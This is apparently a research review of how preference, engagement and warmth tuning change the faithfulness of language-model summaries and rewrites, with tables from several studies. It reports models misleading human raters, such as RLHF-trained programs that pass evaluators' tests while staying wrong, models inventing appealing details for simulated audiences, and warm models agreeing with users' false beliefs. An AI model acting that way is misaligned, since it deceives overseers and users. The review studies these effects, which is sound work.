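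Tuning did not change faithfulness in a consistent direction. Mistral 7B's faithfulness score rose with two kinds of tuning and fell with another, while OLMo 3 improved on most content but got worse on safety. These results count against the idea that any tuning for conversation makes a model less faithful. They don't show whether a particular kind of tuning leads to embellishment, because none of these models has a count of unsupported additions in its rewrites both before and after tuning.

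## Checking what preference training rewarded

Preference training can encourage or discourage embellishment, depending on what raters reward. In one of the first such experiments, the training discouraged embellishment, and the models mostly copied their sources.

### Summarizers that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters saw a text with four summaries and picked the best one. After 60,000 of these choices, the models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

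The researchers then read summaries of 30 texts from each collection and counted how many made only claims that the source supported:

| Training | Reddit: accurate summaries | News: accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised tuning on human summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Preference training | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised tuning, then preference training | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

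Ziegler and colleagues told the raters to penalize inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. The untrained model sometimes copied, and the summaries it copied were accurate. Raters rewarded that accuracy, so the model learned to copy more.

That doesn't explain why raters also preferred the copies to human-written summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters were saving time. Raters can quickly see that a sentence was copied from the article, but they have to read the article properly to check a paraphrase.

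The starting model mattered too. When GPT-2 had already been trained on human summaries, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news after preference training, and its accuracy hardly improved. The KL penalty may be part of the reason.

The same paper has an experiment with the opposite result. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books, and asked raters to pick the most "vividly descriptive" of four continuations. After training on only 5,000 of these choices, the model beat the untrained one in 86% of comparisons. One passage ended with a character named Ailia looking behind her to make sure nobody was following. In a continuation from the untrained model, there were no signs of anyone. One from a trained model introduced someone called Kaya, crouching wide-eyed in the moonlight. Inventing things is legitimate when continuing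 a story, so these are requested additions. But the same method and pretrained model produced copying in one experiment and invented scenery in the other.

### From raters' choices to a model's habits

A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Suppose raters compare two rewrites of the sentence about the Mill Street bakery, equally good except that one adds that the bakery is a family business. Raters who don't look at the source choose that version 70% of the time, because it seems more informative. Raters who check the source always reject it. If raters check the source for one comparison in seven, the version with the added detail wins 0.7 × 6/7, or 60%, of the time.

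The reward model learns only the choices, not the reasons for them. Under its usual loss, a 60% win rate corresponds to a difference in reward of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The language model then trains on that reward. In the best solution to the RLHF objective, the odds of the embellished version rise by a factor of exp(0.41/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. This table assumes that the model embellished 10% of its rewrites at the start:

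| Comparisons checked | Embellished version wins | Embellished rewrites after training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | 60% | 86.5% | 46% |
| 2 in 7 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 in 7 | 40% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Real training is messier than this example. Ziegler and colleagues calculated the best possible reward for a simpler task, and their trained models fell well short of it. Still, the example shows why it matters how often raters check. Even though nobody in it wants false details, they become common if raters don't check most comparisons.

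An unsupported addition is also easy to miss, because a rater has to check the source to notice that "a family business" was added. A clumsy sentence is obvious without the source, so a rater in a hurry will penalize clumsy writing more reliably than invented detail.

Replacing the raters may not help if the new ones also prefer plausible detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then on human preferences. Its developers found that reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters who had supplied no training data for them, only slightly below the 72.4% for raters who had. So the reward models had mostly learned tastes that the two groups shared, which could include a taste for plausible detail.

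### The reward for length

The best-documented preference among raters is for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from preference training came from length alone. They trained versions of Llama 7B on three preference datasets and sorted the outputs into groups of similar length. They then compared the average reward before and after training within each group, where a shift to longer outputs could not explain any increase.

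| Source of preferences | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of answers to general questions | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes on answers to technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Automatically generated preferences in conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% |

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considered nothing except how close an output came to a target length. On the general questions, the resulting model beat the supervised model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary preference training. In conversations, it won 64%, against 63%. (Language models simulating human raters judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may favour length themselves.)

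A rewrite has a fixed amount of source material, so a model that learns to write more must either use more words for the same claims or add new ones. The results give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. On the general questions, choosing the longest of eight outputs from the supervised model gave no advantage, with a win rate of 48%, even though those outputs were longer than the ones from the model trained for length. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model may have learned to be more descriptive instead, but they didn't check whether the descriptions were true.

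### Hallucination rates in InstructGPT

The InstructGPT experiment provides a more direct comparison, because raters marked whether each output made up information in closed-domain tasks. These are tasks such as summarization, in which the output should contain only information from the input. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post from January 2022, gives the rates, along with scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions:

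| Model | Closed-domain hallucination | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| After supervised tuning | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT, after preference training | 17.2% | 0.413 |

InstructGPT's hallucination rate was more than double that of the supervised model, and comparing these two models isolates the effect of preference training. The paper gives InstructGPT's rate as 21% rather than 17.2%, which makes the increase larger. OpenAI emphasized InstructGPT's large improvement over GPT-3 instead.

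Preference training doubled InstructGPT's TruthfulQA score, so the model became more truthful about the world while making up more in tasks where it had a source. A rater who knows that a claim is true may not object to it, even if the source doesn't contain it.

The instructions to raters may have contributed. The developers prioritized helpfulness during training but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An answer with a useful but unsupported detail could have won comparisons in training and counted as a hallucination in the evaluation. This is a guess, since the published rates don't show what the additions were. The rates also combine models of different sizes and cover several tasks, and rewriting made up only 6.6% of the customer prompts.

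The error rates of GPT-2, Llama 7B and GPT-3 no longer matter much because those models are obsolete. But developers still train models on people's choices, so how those choices went wrong is still relevant.

### Mistakes that look correct

If raters can't spot an error, preference training doesn't penalize it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether standard RLHF makes errors harder to spot. Earlier work had used rewards designed to be easy to exploit. The researchers had people judge computer programs and answers to questions from models before and after RLHF, then compared those judgements with the known correct answers.

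"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" found that RLHF made wrong outputs more convincing. In the programming task, the trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the human evaluators designed. The programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

The equivalent in rewriting would be a model that stops inventing details raters check, such as names and dates, but still invents unchecked ones, such as motives and atmosphere. The study doesn't test this. A rater who has the source can find unsupported additions by comparing the two texts, which is usually easier than finding a bug in a program, but raters may not make the comparison.

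### Summaries that became more neutral

In recent work on summarization, preference training instead made the sentiment of summaries flatter. Krasitskii and colleagues measured this with classifiers, and human readers also noticed it. Three people compared 50 pairs of summaries and rated their expressiveness, giving the supervised model's summaries an average of 3.4 and the RLHF model's 2.1.

Krasitskii and colleagues propose that raters disagree about emotional language, which makes neutral words a safer choice. But their own analysis suggests that the KL penalty contributes more than the raters do. They estimated how each part of the training objective affected emotional words, and found that 82% of the KL penalty's effect was negative, compared with 58% of the reward model's. The paper describes the 82% as the penalty's share of all negative effects, but the positive and negative figures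 for each part add up to 100%, so it seems to be a share of the penalty's own effect. If this is right, a model can become blander even when raters don't much dislike lively prose, and checking the preference data alone would not reveal this.

A neutral summary can be unfaithful even if it adds nothing. For example, summarizing an angry post about a landlord as a disagreement about repairs misrepresents the post because it leaves out the anger.

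### Preference pairs chosen for faithfulness

Developers can also build preference data to discourage unsupported claims. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) does this for summaries that explain a hospital stay to the patient. Llama 3.1 8B first drafted a summary from the doctors' notes. The program MedCAT then linked medical terms in the draft and the notes to standard vocabularies, and flagged terms in the draft that the notes didn't support. The model revised the draft, sometimes several times. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revised summaries over the first drafts.

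Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each summary marked the errors. Two of them worked independently on each summary, and the team then resolved any disagreements. Their categories can be grouped into unsupported content and contradictions:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported content | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no further training | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Supervised tuning on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
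| Revised its draft without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revised its draft with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| DPO on the MedCAT pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The total number of errors fell by 48% after DPO. The whole drop was in unsupported content, which fell by two thirds, while the number of contradictions didn't change. This is good evidence for counting the two separately, because training can affect one without the other. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 26 errors to 13, and Gemma 3 4B only from 15 to 13, but a single clinician marked the errors for those models. GPT-5, which the researchers only prompted, made 36 errors.

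Supervised tuning made the model's summaries much less faithful, even though it used summaries written by clinicians. This is probably because clinicians also draw on other records or their knowledge of the patient, so their summaries contain facts that the notes lack. A model that imitates them learns to include such facts but has to make them up. The same could happen in dialogue tuning if people wrote the example responses using knowledge that the model doesn't have.

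When the model revised its drafts with MedCAT's help, contradictions nearly disappeared but unsupported content rose slightly, from 21 to 24. It is puzzling that the successful method, DPO on pairs made this way, had the reverse effect. The counts are small, and the clinicians marked summaries from the test set rather than the training pairs, which may have looked different. DPO may also have learned from some other difference between first drafts and revisions. Either way, no one could have predicted the outcome from the revised summaries alone.

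### Rewarding creative writing and faithfulness

The most relevant experiment for embellishment is a baseline in *HARPO* by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026). The researchers, who work at Huawei, wanted to improve a model's creative writing without making its summaries less faithful. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 3,000 creative-writing prompts with a reward for good writing and none for faithfulness. They then had it summarize 831 documents and answer questions from supplied texts:

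| Training of Qwen3-4B | Summaries with hallucinations (%) | Answers with hallucinations (%) | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 |

When the model was trained with only the writing reward, the share of summaries with hallucinations more than tripled. The training was on creative writing, not summarization, so its effect seems to have carried over from one task to another. The explanation for embellished rewrites depends on this kind of carry-over. But hallucinations in answers to questions fell slightly, so the effect did not spread to every task.

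The summaries also grew steadily longer during this training, although the writing reward was supposed to take conciseness into account. A longer summary is more likely to contain an error, and one error makes the whole summary count as hallucinated. But if the risk per word had stayed the same, the summaries would have had to become about 3.7 times as long to account for the whole increase in hallucination.

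The results also call for caution because Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The model trained with only the writing reward also had different training data from the model trained with only the faithfulness reward, so the two differ in more than their rewards. The researchers measured hallucinations with their own reward model. On summaries labelled by people, 81% of those it flagged contained hallucinations, but it caught only 61% of the summaries that did. Using the same reward model for training and evaluation could make HARPO look more faithful than it is, since a model can learn to avoid only the hallucinations that the reward model detects. This matters less for the increase to 24.31%, because that version was trained without a faithfulness reward.

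HARPO itself gives credit for good writing only when the judge finds no unsupported text:

reward = 1 + W, if the judge flags nothing
reward = −s, if it flags a share s of the text

where W is the score for writing. A beautifully written summary with a tenth of its text flagged gets −0.1, exactly the same as a dull one with a tenth flagged. Averaging the two rewards already ranks any clean summary at least as high as any flagged one, if W runs from 0 to 1. But when all of the model's attempts contain hallucinations, averaging still favours the best-written attempt, while HARPO favours the one with the least unsupported text.

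The order of training also had a large effect. HARPO starts mostly with creative writing and gradually shifts to tasks that require faithfulness. When Yu and colleagues reversed the order, the hallucination rate for summaries was 9.64%, higher than before any of this training, even though the reward still penalized hallucinations. Training a model for lively writing last may therefore undo some earlier work on faithfulness.

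### Inspecting preference data

Together, these experiments show that preference training has no fixed effect on added detail. The same general method led models to copy when raters valued easily checked accuracy, and to hallucinate more when the reward was for creative writing. To predict how preference training will affect rewrites, a developer has to examine the preferences or other source of reward, such as an audience's choices.

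The easiest place to start is the instructions to raters, which should show whether raters had the source in front of them, whether they had to read it, and whether a true but unsupported detail counted against an output. The time raters spent on each comparison also matters, because raters who took thirty seconds over two rewrites of a 1,000-word article can't have checked much.

The next step is to test whether raters tended to choose texts with more unsupported additions. This requires pairs in which both texts rewrite or summarize a known source. A reader who doesn't know which text won counts the additions in each that the source doesn't support. If the text with more of them wins well over half the time, raters may prefer added detail. About 200 pairs with unequal counts give a good chance of distinguishing a 60% win rate from an even split.

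Since raters also like longer texts, the analysis has to separate additions from length. One way is to fit the model

log-odds that text A wins = a × (additions in A − additions in B) + b × (words in A − words in B)

If a is positive, raters tended to prefer the text with more additions even when the lengths were equal. An a of 0.41 corresponds to the 60% win rate in the bakery example. If a is near zero and b is positive, raters rewarded length, and the longer texts may also have contained more additions. The model should also include clarity and tone if they have been scored, because a well-written text could win despite its additions.

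Singhal and colleagues also tried to separate length from other preferences by balancing the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On the general questions, the reward model's accuracy then fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. This suggests that it had mostly learned a preference for longer answers from those ratings. In the conversations, however, the reward model still favoured longer responses almost as strongly after balancing.

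A developer with access to the reward model can also test it directly, using pairs that differ in one detail. For the bakery sentence, the pair might be:

- "The Mill Street bakery opens at seven o'clock in the morning, and its bread has generally sold out by midday."
- "The Mill Street bakery, a family business, opens at seven o'clock, and its bread has generally sold out by midday."

Each has three more words than the plain formal version, but the source implies "in the morning" and contains nothing about a family. If the reward model consistently scores the second kind higher across a few hundred such pairs, it is rewarding unsupported additions. This test is especially useful when the preference data consists of open conversation, where there is no source to check against. The *HARPO* baseline suggests that a reward learned or applied in one kind of writing can affect another.

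Even with these checks, it is still necessary to count unsupported additions in the model's own rewrites before and after training. The results in these experiments changed with the starting model, the KL penalty and the order of training, none of which can be seen in the preference data.

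## Experiments that train for audience appeal or warmth

In the *HARPO* baseline, the reward came from a judge of good writing. Engagement training can also reward whatever an audience likes, which is a cruder signal. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models on an audience's choices and then checked the models' texts against the sources. This study is the closest test so far of whether engagement training leads to unsupported additions.

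Two other studies trained models to sound warm. They tested answers to questions, so they provide less evidence about rewriting, but their conflicting explanations for the errors they found show which controls a study of embellishment needs.

### Writing for a simulated audience

El and Zou's models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. El and Zou asked for both appeal and accuracy in each task. For the posts, they asked for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". They didn't ask for new facts, so a factual claim in a post that isn't in the article is an unsupported addition.

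The two models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each wrote two versions for every source, and 20 readers, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini from short character sketches, chose between them. One sketch described Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and another described a washed-up actor who is sick of his character's catchphrase.

The readers saw both versions but not the source, so they had little chance of spotting an appealing invention.

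El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the version that most readers preferred and discards the other. The model then learns to write the winning version, including the reasoning it produced beforehand. If s is the source and w is the winning version, training minimizes

−log p(w | s)

This is ordinary supervised tuning, and the audience's only influence is on which texts the model imitates.

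The second method, text feedback, also uses the readers' comments. GPT-4o-mini wrote down each reader's thoughts about the two versions, and the model in training learned to predict them. The loss becomes

−log p(w | s) − Σ log p(tᵢ | s, both versions)

where t₁ to t₂₀ are the 20 readers' comments. El and Zou reasoned that a comment can show which part of a pitch appealed to a reader, while a vote applies to the pitch as a whole.

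El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new sources for each task, using simulated readers to compare each trained model's output with the untrained model's. After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons, and Llama's won 52.4%. In sales, Llama's pitches won 55.9%, but Qwen's won only 50.5%. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%).

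### Checking the texts for new claims

El and Zou used GPT-4o to compare each text with its source. For campaign statements and posts, GPT-4o checked whether the text introduced any numbers, statistics or other quantitative claims that the source did not explicitly contain. They call a positive result disinformation.

Like any check for new numbers, this one misses added details that contain no numbers. It also flags figures that the source implies but never states, such as the count of three fugitives.

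In the check for sales pitches, GPT-4o had to judge whether a pitch directly or indirectly recommended, justified or minimized conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under the law. The question didn't mention the product description, although GPT-4o had it.

In these results, the percentages in brackets are changes relative to the untrained model:

| Check | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
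|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| New figures in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| New figures in campaign statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| New figures in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
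| New figures in posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

The paper's abstract describes the largest of these changes as "188.6% more disinformation". In absolute terms, GPT-4o found new figures in about 17 of Qwen's 1,024 posts before training and 49 after text feedback. The difference is real, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check after training.

For Llama, the number of posts with new figures fell instead, from about 80 to 68 or 57, depending on the training method. Before training, Llama already added figures to more posts than Qwen did after either kind of training.

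One published example shows a clear unsupported addition. The source described a case for a Garmin watch without giving its material, and the untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material either. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone.

Another example is closer to a contradiction. An article about a bombing in Quetta reported at least 78 deaths. The untrained model's post gave no number, the post after rejection fine-tuning gave the right one, and the post after text feedback incorrectly said 80. Some of the increase in new figures may come from trained models using more figures overall.

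### Small rates and a second audience

Misrepresentation in sales rose in all four cases, but the numbers are too small to show much. For Llama, about 23 pitches contained misrepresentation before training and 25 or 27 did after. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's check three times and averaged the results. Two of the three runs gave the untrained Llama a rate of 2.54%, as did two of the three runs for each trained version. Most of the apparent increase comes from the other run on the untrained model, which gave 1.76%.

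The rises in new figures in campaign statements are also uncertain. With 1,024 texts, a rate near 6% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, and none of the four rises is much larger than that. That all four went in the same direction is some evidence of a real increase.

El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a second audience, in which each simulated reader had only an age, sex, education level, income level and urban or rural home. These are the rates of new figures in posts:

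| Model and audience | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, character sketches | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, character sketches | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

The first column gives a sense of how much the rates vary by chance. The untrained models hadn't learned from either audience, and their instructions didn't describe the readers, so their rates should have been about the same in both experiments. Llama's differed by 1.9 points, nearly as much as the largest fall after training, so its apparent improvement may well be chance.

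Qwen's increase after text feedback is better supported, because it appeared with both audiences and was larger than the difference between the two untrained rates. Its increase after rejection fine-tuning appeared only with the first audience. Misrepresentation in sales rose again in all four cases with the second audience. The largest rise was for Llama with text feedback, from 2.44% to 3.58%. For campaign statements, the average relative change was zero.

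The automated judge, GPT-4o, also adds some uncertainty. For each of the three checks in the first table, people agreed with it on 18 of 20 sample texts. That is good agreement, but the samples are too small to establish how often GPT-4o wrongly flags a text. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clean posts, those errors would account for about 10 of the 17 posts it flagged for untrained Qwen. A constant rate of such errors wouldn't create an increase, but it would make the relative increase look smaller than it was.

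If models invented details to please the audience, appeal and invention should rise together. El and Zou report a strong correlation in eight of ten cases, but each case includes only the untrained model and two trained versions of it. The exceptions count against this explanation. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won 50.1% of comparisons, so they were hardly more appealing than before, yet misrepresentation had its largest relative increase. Llama's posts became more appealing but contained fewer new figures.

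### From persuasion to rewriting

The developers of both models had already tuned them for instructions and conversation before El and Zou trained them, so the experiment tests what extra engagement training does to a finished chatbot. It doesn't measure the effect of the earlier tuning, which may account for some of Llama's 7.78%.

The task also differs from style transfer, such as making a paragraph more formal, where the writer should keep everything in the original. Someone who turns an article into a post has to choose what to mention and persuade readers that it matters, which gives them more reason to add a striking number. The result is most relevant to requests such as "make it more engaging" and least relevant to requests for a paraphrase or a change of formality.

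El and Zou also trained and tested each model on the same kind of writing, so their results don't show whether a model that learns to invent details in one task would do so in others, as seems to have happened in the *HARPO* baseline. The results do show that a model trained only for appeal can invent details even when told to stay faithful.

### Training for warmth

Warmth means sounding friendly and caring, which is different from being interesting. But if a friendlier manner can change the claims in a model's answers, it might also change the claims in its rewrites.

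The main experiment on warmth first appeared in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), extends one of the controls to another model. The researchers took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. They then trained five models to imitate the new replies: Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) and GPT-4o itself.

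GPT-4o produced the training data by style transfer. Ibrahim and colleagues prompted it to preserve every fact but also to express empathy specific to the user's situation and include occasional asides. GPT-4o may have added details of its own, which the models would then have learned to imitate. Ibrahim and colleagues read 50 of the warm rewrites to confirm that GPT-4o had done the task, which is a looser check than counting additions.

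They tested the models on four sets of questions with known answers:

| Test | Subject | Average rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as conversation | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other false claims | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

A regression that adjusts for the model and test puts the average rise at 7.43 points. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points must describe particular models and conditions, since the averages are mostly lower. The average gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 12.1 points when it contained both a false belief and an emotion.

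Ibrahim and colleagues then looked for other explanations for the rise in errors. Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the small Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

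### The cold-style control

Any further tuning can damage a model, whatever the style of the examples. For the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues therefore made a cold version of the same conversations, with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies, and tuned three of the models on it.

The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. This is good evidence that tuning on these conversations doesn't always reduce accuracy.

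The comparison with cold-trained models is weaker evidence about how much harm warmth does. Training on concise, factual replies may teach a model to answer more carefully, so part of the gap between the cold and warm models may be a benefit of cold training rather than a harm of warm training. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. They also didn't run the cold control on the two smallest models, Llama 8B and Mistral Small, and Llama 8B was the one that lost general knowledge.

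Tuning a model on the original replies would have separated the two effects, because it would have used the same conversations without changing their tone in either direction.

### The same-data control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added that missing model. They prepared 15,870 ShareGPT conversations in three versions. The first kept the original replies, and the second used warm rewrites based on the instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues. The third, called adaptive, was direct for factual questions, firm when correcting a user, professional on risky subjects and warm in response to distress.

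They tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters each, using identical settings for all three versions. The model tuned on the original replies is the same-data control. It allows researchers to split the total change into two parts:

warm − untuned = (control − untuned) + (warm − control)

The first part is the effect of tuning on these conversations at all, and the second is the effect of replacing the original replies with warm ones. In the table, each cell gives the score of the untuned model, then the control, then the warm model:

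| Test | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.39, 0.25, 0.41 | 0.83, 0.84, 0.80 | 0.82, 0.55, 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.74, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.82, 0.73, 0.76 | 0.73, 0.70, 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 0.66, 0.64, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.49, 0.35, 0.44 |
| MedQA | 0.59, 0.57, 0.56 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.58, 0.59 |

The control models, trained on the original replies, often had score losses as large as the warm models' or larger. Llama's TruthfulQA score fell by 0.09 after training on either set of replies. Its GSM8K score fell by 0.14 after training on the original replies and rose by 0.02 after training on the warm ones. Averaged over the three models on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, scores fell by 0.063 for the controls and 0.059 for the warm models. A researcher who compared only the untuned and warm models would have attributed the entire 0.059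 loss to warmth.

Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between training and testing, since ShareGPT consists of long conversations and most of the tests are single questions. To test this, they tuned the models on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, most from the training portions of related datasets. After warm tuning on these examples, Llama's score fell by only 0.01 on GSM8K and did not fall on TruthfulQA or TriviaQA. The result fits their explanation, but some of the examples trained the models directly for the tests, and the experiment had no comparison model tuned without a change of tone.

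### How far the rebuttal reaches

Shi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is." In the body of the paper, they more cautiously attribute the losses to both the conversations and the tone, and their results support this explanation.

TriviaQA provides the clearest evidence for an effect of warmth. Llama lost 0.02 with the original replies and 0.06 with the warm ones, while Qwen lost 0.05 and 0.09, so for both models the loss was 0.04 larger with the warm replies. On these figures, tuning alone explains a third of the warm Llama model's loss and a little over half of the warm Qwen model's. But DeepSeek showed the reverse, losing 0.14 with the original replies and only 0.05 with the warm ones.

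A difference of 0.04 is 20 questions out of 500, and the scoring may explain some of it. Shi and colleagues counted a TriviaQA answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording, apart from minor formatting, and they note that a paraphrase can lose marks. A warm model is more likely to surround an answer with other words. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the meaning of each answer, so differences in wording are less likely to explain their 4.9-point rise on the same test.

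Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that involved no training. Shi and colleagues gave the original Llama model a system prompt asking for warmth in every reply. Its accuracy fell from 0.743 with a minimal prompt to 0.579 on TruthfulQA, and from 0.550 to 0.426 on MedQA. Both tests were multiple-choice, so wordy answers are a less likely explanation. Tuning can't be the cause because the model's weights were the same under both prompts. A prompt that put accuracy before warmth raised both scores, so the fall wasn't just a reaction to a longer prompt. However, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by only about 0.01 and 0.02 on the two tests.

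The 0.14 fall in the GSM8K score after tuning doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse at mathematics, because changing the prompt had a larger effect. With the warm system prompt, the untuned Llama model's score rose from 0.39 to 0.65, possibly because the more detailed prompt helped it organize its reasoning.

The test prompt may also have hidden some effects of warmth. The untuned Llama model's scores in the tuning experiment match its scores under the minimal prompt on ten of the eleven tests. That prompt told the model to avoid emotional language. If the warm models received it too, they were told to suppress the trait under study. Any suppression was incomplete, since the warm Llama model still scored 4.28 out of 5 for empathy in counselling, compared with 3.25 for the control.

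We also can't subtract Shi and colleagues' control losses from the earlier results. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, though they went through the data once instead of twice. They also doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Their models were smaller than any of the three models in the cold-style control, and heavier training on smaller models could easily do more damage. The two studies are compatible if tuning on ShareGPT harms small models and warmth has a separate effect that varies by model.

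Shi and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on empathy. Its counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA score fell from 0.35 to 0.29. They didn't train a comparison model on the same prompts with a different reward, a weakness they criticize in the earlier study. The result also comes from a single run.

### Choosing what to compare

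A same-data control should differ from the trained model only in the feature under study. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the control learned from the original ChatGPT replies, while the warm model learned from rewritten versions. Rewriting may have corrected mistakes or tidied the reasoning as well as adding warmth, which could help explain why the warm models sometimes did better than the controls. Training the control on neutral paraphrases by the same rewriting model would ensure that both models learned from rewritten replies.

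The choice of comparison can even reverse the conclusion. One of Shi and colleagues' tests, MASK, measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. After tuning on ShareGPT, the three models scored as follows:

| Replies used for tuning | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Warm | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Adaptive | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

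Warmth seems to make all three models less honest when compared with the adaptive replies, but more honest when compared with the original replies. The adaptive replies included firm corrections of users' mistakes, which may have taught honesty directly. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison with cold replies has the same problem, because a difference between two altered styles doesn't show which one caused it.

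Repeating the training would also help, because without several runs of each version it's hard to tell an effect of tone from random variation between runs. Shi and colleagues tested 500 questions on TriviaQA but only 125 examples on MASK, where Qwen's score doubled after tuning on replies with no obvious connection to honesty.

### Answers and rewrites

Both warmth studies test question answering, not rewriting, so neither shows whether warm models make more unsupported additions. An answer can be right or wrong whether or not it contains such an addition. Ibrahim and colleagues asked a warm Qwen model in which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born. It correctly said Algeria, then added the "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He grew up in Oran and left for Paris as a teenager, so scoring only the country would miss the false detail.

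Warm phrases aren't evidence of embellishment. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring stock phrases separately from false agreement, because counting phrases doesn't show what a model has endorsed. It also doesn't show whether a rewrite contains new claims.

Training for warmth might make rewrites more faithful in one respect. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models', because the warm models were more likely to agree with the belief. A faithful rewrite keeps the source's claims, including the false ones, so a model that readily agrees with what the user has written might be less likely to correct or soften those claims. It could still add friendly details of its own.

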